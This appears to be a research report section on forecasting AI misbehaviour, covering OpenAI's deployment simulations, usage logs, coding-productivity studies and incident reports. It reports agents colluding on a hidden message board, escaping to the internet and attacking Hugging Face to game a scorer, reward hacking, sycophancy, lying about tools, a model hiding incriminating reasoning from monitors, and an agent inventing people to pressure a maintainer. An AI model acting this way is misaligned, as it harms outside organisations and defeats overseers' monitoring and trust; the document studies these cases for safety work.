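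The evidence therefore doesn't support the first hypothesis, and it supports the second only weakly. Three of the nine behaviours account for nearly all of simulation's advantage over difficult prompts. For help with non-violent crime, the observed rate was 11.4 per 100,000. The difficult prompts forecast 0.7 and simulation forecast 12.0. A line through three points is a poor basis for any forecast, so some of the advantage may come more from how scores were converted to rates than from the prompts.

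The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT conversations at a rate above about 3 in 100,000. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none. At the threshold rate, a behaviour would occur about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The team assumed that its audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. If the audit is less sensitive, the result provides little evidence about behaviours near the threshold.

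### Why a high correlation didn't beat the baseline

Across 20 behaviours and three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is consistent with the failure to beat the baseline, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that separates the common from the rare will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline, with a median multiplicative error of about 1.5× for both.

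The registered test also gives common behaviours far more weight. When a behaviour has a forecast rate p and an observed rate q, both small, the penalty for the error is approximately

q·ln(q/p) − q + p

Doubling both rates doubles the penalty, so the penalty for underestimating by half is 100 times as large for a behaviour seen 200 times in 100,000 answers as for one seen twice. A few common behaviours determined the result, as these rates per 100,000 answers show.

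| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

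Simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while the previous-rate baseline missed it completely. But simulation also predicted that false facts would become less than half as common, and they became more common. Its advantage on the first behaviour and its disadvantage on the second nearly cancel. Simulation is worse than the baseline on average because of its large error on calculator hacking, explained below, without which the two methods would be almost level.

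Simulation's forecast was closer than the baseline's for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. The baseline forecasts no change, so it is hard to beat when rates change little. This pattern is useful because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model, but a developer learns which rates changed a lot only after release.

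The same problem affects the best-known figure in the paper. Where rates changed by at least 1.5×, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for difficult prompts. These cases all involve harmful answers and are pooled over three releases. (For all tracked behaviours, simulation's figure is 84%.) Three of the six misses for difficult prompts concern extremism. No model had failed on any of those prompts, so the scores were tied, and the team counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and difficult prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

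Because developers have the forecast before release, it is more useful for them to know how often simulation was right when it forecast a large change. Among the harmful-answer categories, simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5× in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10.

These directions come from comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so an error common to both cancels out. Simulated harassment, for example, was too low by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in all three releases, an error regular enough that a developer could correct it by multiplying. But simulated hate speech was too low by a factor of 1.9 for GPT-5.1, too high by 1.6 for GPT-5.2, and too low by 1.6 for GPT-5.4, so a correction learned from one release would have made the next forecast worse.

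### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI had not been tracking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI named this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking. It had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in these releases, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

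When the team later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the automated audit detected the behaviour. The replayed conversations had begun with GPT-5, which didn't do this, so ordinary requests were enough to elicit it from the new model. Fitting a curve to earlier rates could not have revealed it. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour that the auditors already knew about, and Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of what the audit can detect.

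Simulation was better at finding the behaviour than at forecasting its rate. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the observed rate was 35.2, an error of 21×. The forecast was that calculator hacking would be about six times rarer than in GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common. The baseline, which assumes that the previous model's rate will continue, was off by a factor of only 3.2. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model two releases after GPT-5.4. The simulation had improved by then, but the error for GPT-5.4 is a reason to wait for the observed rate before relying on that result.

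### Changed traffic and imperfect reproduction

A forecast can fail because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. Let r(X→Y) be the simulated rate for model X on conversations that began with model Y, and r(X) the observed rate for X. Then

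r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right keeps the model and the simulation the same and changes only the conversations, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second keeps the model and the kind of traffic the same and compares simulation with reality. The factors can offset each other. If changed traffic raises the forecast by 50% and the simulation produces only half the true rate, the forecast is 75% of the observed rate, a smaller error than either factor would cause alone.

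For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from flaws in the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what people ask. The team suspects the main flaw was that it generated answers with different software from the live service, and it has since fixed this.

The replay results are weaker evidence about changes in use. These models followed each other within months, in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A developer also can't measure the first factor before release, because the new model's real conversations don't exist yet.

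Which conversations are replayed makes some difference. The team sampled from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but its later analysis suggests the most recent weeks would have been better. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile this reverses, so the largest changes tended to come with new models.

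OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, although forecasts from the highest elicitation probabilities might extend it to rarer failures.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay than chats because the files and services they worked on have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, and used it to replay about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's staff.

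They gave this tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

In the realism test, a judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no help, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

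The team had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so it hadn't simply chosen a weak judge. But both were versions of GPT-5.4 and may have had the same blind spots. Simulated sessions can also look convincing but still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself was the more direct check. OpenAI says the simulated rates of misalignment were just about within the error bars of the real ones.

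Later system cards report similar tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the judge picked the simulated session in 47.5% of pairs. The figure fell to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and was 42.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last two tests used a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figure may have fallen only because the judge was better at spotting simulations.

One forecast from these replays was that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw an increase of similar size. The card gives no figures for this agreement, and the test was not fully independent because some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is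 still some evidence that the method can predict the direction of change in agents' behaviour.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, was forecast to take fewer serious actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. Across 54,218 replayed tasks, the monitor flagged 34 such actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, a difference too large to be chance. Astra may not behave better by that much, because the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, though the difference in flagged actions persisted when OpenAI left out such cases. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about its internal use, not as a forecast for customers.

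### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used, could be used instead. WildChat's conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with much older models. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Predictions from replaying WildChat conversations had an average multiplicative error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 2.5× to 3.1×, though the difference could be due to chance.

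*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. WildChat rates correlated with observed rates at 0.65. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though people wrote the prompts more than a year before that model existed.

Forecasts were much worse for six behaviours that the authors associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. Their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. That average probably exaggerates the typical difference. A few extreme misses must account for most of it, because 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate. These behaviours were also significantly harder to forecast on a second measure, which allows for small counts, probably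 because WildChat contains little tool use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Companies can't share their users' conversations with each other, but WildChat allows comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its prompts with 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer was misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that generates scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

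That agreement is surprising, since greetings and homework questions have little in common with Petri's scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether both methods detect a general tendency towards safe behaviour or mostly reflect ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They also had no observed rates for the other companies' models, so they couldn't test whether the ranking predicts how those models behave in use.

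### Whether later releases confirmed the forecasts

The method's fifth step, checking forecasts after release, has proved hard to repeat. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and described them as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Three months later, it said it had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's observed rates. It promised to make such checks a priority.

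The GPT-5.5 card forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 answers. The GPT-5.6 card forecasts 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol but lists no significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the apparent sixfold fall therefore probably comes from the changes to the simulation rather than from better behaviour.

The GPT-5.6 card reports a check of the simulation itself, in which OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2× for harmful answers and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, and several of the misalignment errors were too large to be chance. These figures measure only the error from reproducing conversations imperfectly, so the full forecast error could be larger or smaller once traffic changes.

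The card also lists four statistically significant changes forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 30% in false claims of finished work. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing many behaviours at once. With 20 behaviours, about two would appear significant even if no rate had changed, so some of these forecasts may be noise.

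### A procedure that has to be run for each model

Deployment simulation gives no formula that relates behaviour to compute, size or release date. OpenAI needed GPT-5.4 itself to forecast how the model would behave. In that respect the method is more like a series of well-organised case studies than a law. The method's record of errors might carry over from one model to the next, but only if OpenAI keeps the measurements comparable.

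The observed rates from the four releases suggest why a fitted curve wouldn't do the same job. They are again per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

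Nine categories of harmful answers have published rates for all four models, and in six of them the rate changed direction at least once. A forecast that each rate would keep moving in the same direction as before would have been right in 7 of 18 cases for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while simulation was right in 13. The trend across releases would therefore have been a poor guide to the next model's behavior, even though each model was closely related to the last. Four releases are too few to rule out a longer trend, however, and OpenAI also changed its system prompts over this period.

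This advantage requires a trained model, so unlike a scaling law for loss, a simulation can't help developers decide whether to spend money on training. It can only inform later decisions, such as whether to release the model, delay it or train it further.

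## Records of how released systems are used

After releasing a model, a developer can use logs to see what people do with it, instead of simulating use. These logs come too late to inform the decision to release the model, but they can show whether trends measured in tests continue in use. The most detailed published records cover agents and programming.

### How long agents work on their own

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of logs from late 2025 and early 2026. One comes from Claude Code, its coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API, which connects other companies' software to its models and where Anthropic sees only individual calls.

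In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

That rise corresponds to a doubling about every four months, which probably matches recent estimates for METR's time horizon only by coincidence. Typical turns did not get longer, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the longest turns shortened partly because the number of users doubled within weeks and partly because people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. Changes in the mix of users and tasks can therefore lower this measure even as the models become more capable.

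More experienced users also supervise the agent differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving every step and instead watch for problems. Learning may not account for all of the difference. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September, so people with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from the start. Even so, a safety plan that relies on users approving every action could become less realistic even if the model doesn't change.

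Similarly, human involvement in the API sample was lower for more complex tasks. Claude, which classified the calls, judged that a person was involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. It classed only 0.8% of calls as irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions.

### Turn length, time horizons and "deployment overhang"

Anthropic compares a 99.9th percentile turn length of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. METR's figure is the time a person would need for a task, while Anthropic's is the time the agent ran in one turn. For example, an agent might build a feature that would take a person five hours by working for 12 minutes, asking the programmer a question, and then working for another 8 minutes. This is a five-hour task on METR's scale, but the agent's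 longest turn is 12 minutes.

Turn length also depends on speed. Anthropic offers a mode of Opus 4.6 that writes 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the agent spent the whole turn writing. METR's figure is also based on the agent succeeding half the time without anyone stepping in, whereas turns are counted however they end.

Anthropic nevertheless sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites as evidence that turn length rose smoothly across model releases, whereas a rise caused only by better models should have come in jumps. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

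The evidence for an overhang is weaker than the name suggests. Users may take up a new model gradually, which would smooth out any jumps. The staff figures show that autonomy and success rose together, but not that the staff could safely have given the agent more autonomy at any point. The size of an overhang also depends on how much failure a user will accept. Opus 4.5 has an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on METR's tasks, so someone who needs reliable work may have little unused autonomy to give. If an overhang exists, agents could start working on their own for much longer without a better model, and a trend across released models would not predict the change.

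### Success by task length in real use

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closer to METR's measure. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million API transcripts, all from November 2025. Claude estimated how long a person would need for each task and judged whether the model had succeeded. Anthropic fitted a straight line relating success rate to task length across types of task. In METR's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the sample, has a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. Anthropic's line reached 50% at about 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai.

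Anthropic's explanation is that users choose tasks they expect to work, and can break up a task and correct the model as it goes. Either habit can make success rates fall less as tasks get longer. Suppose the model succeeds on 90% of the long tasks that suit it and 10% of those that don't. A test with equal numbers of both gives a 50% success rate. If users learn to tell them apart and bring four suitable tasks for every unsuitable one, the success rate in use is 74%. Choosing matters less for short tasks if the model does nearly all of them well. With success rates of 95% and 85%, the same four-to-one mix raises the average only from 90% to 93%.

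Users can raise a model's success rate by correcting it. Suppose a short task has one step, a long task has four, and the model gets each step right 84% of the time. If the user notices every failed step and asks for one more attempt, independent of the first, each step succeeds 97.4% of the time.

| Invented example | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of suitable and unsuitable tasks | 90% | 50% |
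| Users choose mostly suitable tasks | 93% | 74% |
| No correction | 84% | 50% |
| One retry of each failed step | 97% | 90% |

In both examples, the same model is tested and used. In the earlier notation for the deployed rate, choosing tasks changes the shares wₖ, and correcting the model changes the rates rₖ.

The difference between the two services fits this account. According to the full report, Claude succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations, where users can go back and forth, and 49% of API transcripts, which are single exchanges. API success was lower even though the tasks were shorter, taking a person an average of 1.7 hours compared with 3.1 for Claude.ai tasks. But API tasks were also more often about computing, and a single exchange from the middle of a longer job is hard to judge, so correction by users may explain only part of the difference.

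The 19-hour figure calls for particular caution because it is far above the average length of a Claude.ai task and so depends heavily on the slope of the fitted line. Claude also estimated the task lengths and judged whether the tasks succeeded, and a transcript doesn't show whether any code it contains failed the following week. The success estimates still matter for forecasts, since allowing for failures lowered Anthropic's estimate of how much AI could add to annual growth in American labour productivity from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 using Claude.ai data, or 1.0 using API data.

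Success rates in use can also stay flat as models improve if people give better models harder tasks. Anthropic expects people to give Claude harder tasks as it improves, but it expects Claude to succeed more often too. The same model can succeed more often with some users than with others. In data from February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the gap remained after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country.

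How much a model decides for itself also varies by product. Anthropic (2026) rated this on a scale from 1 to 5 in its June edition. Among sessions that used Sonnet models, the average was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, whereas the typical Claude Code session took one prompt. Part of the gap may exist because different people choose different products, but a forecast based on the model alone would still miss it.

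### From lines of code to released software

Programming leaves records of output as well as of conversations. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked in June 2025 for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is merged into the main code. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

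AI fairly clearly contributed to that increase, but it may not have caused all of it, and the size of its effect is uncertain. The team's main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, attributes a 1.46-fold rise to AI. About 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

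Reviewers couldn't keep up with the added code. The company's number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which, given the growth in pull requests, implies that roughly nine times as many were merged or closed without human review. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, but that measure of quality would miss many defects.

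The count of pull requests also doesn't show whether the software reached anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting code, from writing to release. They matched people who adopted an AI tool with similarly active people from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone. Their effects add up to 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but only 30% more releases. Agents working alone account for 34 percentage points of the increase in commits, but the team gives no separate effect on releases for them. Without those points, the increase in commits is 145%, still much larger than the 30% increase in releases.

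The table shows the gain on each measure 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The middle column comes from a formula explained below.

| Increase in | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
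| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with more human work. If one stage's output is multiplied by G and the human work at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

G′ = [θ·G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous one, and ρ measures how easily extra output from the previous stage can replace human work. The best fit for autocomplete is θ ≈ 0.75 and ρ ≈ −3, so extra code is a poor substitute for the work of assembling, reviewing and publishing it. With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%. Supervised agents raised releases by more than that, probably because they also help with later stages. The formula is a simplification with two constants fitted to five data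 points, and the team treats it as suggestive.

Some of the apparent loss may come from how it is measured. Agents tend to write wordier code, which inflates the line count. The release figures cover only the small minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. The percentages are also averages of individual changes. If one person goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total output rises by 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active, so the headline figure would greatly overstate growth in total code. However, the team reports that the decline from code to releases appears at every level of activity.

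Releasing more apps does not necessarily lead to more use. Apple's app store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the apps released each month in 2025 received about as many ratings in total during their first three months as those released each month in 2024. The new apps may be poor, or people may not be finding them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

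Other records also show smaller gains than the amount of AI-written code might suggest. He and colleagues cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, though having more work could also have led them to use AI more. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but according to the study's published data record, AI raised developers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%.

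### Better models or more practised users

Predictions about use depend on whether these gains come from newer models or from people learning to use the models. If they come from newer models, the next release should bring another gain, but if they come from practice, output could keep rising without a new model and then level off. The two studies of coding output give some support to different explanations.

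He and colleagues found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use, but they couldn't attribute any of the rise to particular models. In their test, a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues instead attribute increases in output mainly to the models. They found that among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect on commits rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose model didn't change, showed no such rise.

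The timing supports the interpretation of Demirer's team, but everyone in that group started at about the same time, so a newer model always coincided with more experience. Developers may also have less to learn about using autocomplete than about using an agent. Randomly assigning models to developers would separate the effect of the model from that of experience. Comparing an older model with a newer one might also avoid the refusals METR met when it asked developers to work without AI.

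A comparison of work done with and without AI can depend on who does the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in public projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared in results weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it.

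Outsiders can repeat an analysis of public code, but not most of the other studies. The company that He's team studied is anonymous and its data are private, and Demirer's team relied partly on confidential records from Microsoft. Anthropic chooses which measures of its users' conversations to publish and, to protect privacy, leaves out any group of similar requests with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, this excludes any kind of request that makes up less than one in 2,000, and calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 was rarer than that.

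## Incident reports and behaviour no test was tracking

Usage statistics that leave out rare requests will also miss rare failures. An incident report traces one failure back to its causes, so it can cover behaviour that nobody had thought to count, such as calculator hacking before OpenAI noticed it. The details that matter for forecasting are what the developer had measured beforehand, which conditions differed when the failure happened, whether any trend pointed towards such a failure, and whether anything predicted the event itself.

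### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release. Results from its standard tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it, and the company went ahead because of the positive results from users.

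The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is a failure of external validity in the sense used by König and colleagues, because each test measured the effect of one change without the others, and that effect was different when the changes were combined.

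Another flaw in the A/B test was that it measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and a model can do well on these by flattering users. A test with ten times as many users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, was that it had focused on short-term feedback and not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. The service was also far larger than any trial, with 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more of them were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

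OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o involve new post-training, so a scaling law based on model size or pretraining compute would have predicted little or no change. The direction of the change was easier to predict from the training method, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers and a reward based on their ratings should make such answers more common. That reasoning doesn't show how large the effect would be or whether it would outweigh the other rewards.

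### Agents that were meant to work alone

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI began as a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do, and meant each agent to work alone without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents instead communicated through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of this.

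OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

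At most a few per cent of the agents therefore took part, but that share doesn't measure how likely an agent would be to do so on its own. One agent reasoned that it should not harm an outside company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that answers are independent. Here, one agent's message could change what hundreds of others did, so even an accurate failure rate for isolated agents could have been far too low for the group.

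Some evidence had pointed in this direction beforehand. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of an earlier METR report, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. OpenAI later found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. But by then it had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the monitors it had in May might not have shown the same rise.

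None of this evidence was a forecast of the event. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had wrong when she joined METR's investigation, including the number of agents, how much they communicated and their willingness to risk failing their own tasks for the group. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, or that one agent created the others. The attack was already public by then, so even an expert who knew it had happened guessed wrong about its basic form.

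OpenAI had direct warnings. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this activity was. The company's monitors, which read models' written reasoning, were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. Acting on these observations earlier would have been more useful than a better forecast.

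### How the explanation changed

The first explanation of the agents' motive was incomplete. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found a month later that, within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject flags obtained by the wrong method, although it made no such check. A developer who relied on the first explanation might have hidden the answers better and left the main incentive in place.

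Difficult tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. METR says that some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw involved could not be exploited.

A later analysis by Knox and two co-authors adds a possible cause. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article relaying an October report in Fortune, says that the test gave the same failing grade to an agent that admitted defeat and one caught cheating. Suppose success scores 1, honest failure scores 0 and being caught costs F. On an impossible task, cheating raises the expected score if the chance c of escaping detection satisfies

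c > F/(1 + F)

With no penalty, any chance of escape makes an attempt worthwhile, but a penalty of 1 means the chance must exceed 50%. Knox thinks this incentive is probably one reason for the behaviour, and it would apply to many tests unrelated to hacking.

### Similar incidents at very different rates

The attack led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six of 141,006 runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left it connected to the internet.

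The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

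Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a test, which removed a reason to stop. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may therefore do harm it would otherwise avoid. The usual worry about test recognition is the opposite, that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate case in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

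The table shows how many runs included at least one unauthorised or unsanctioned action. The split by model follows from AISI's statement that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in one run.

| Tests | Runs | Runs with an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
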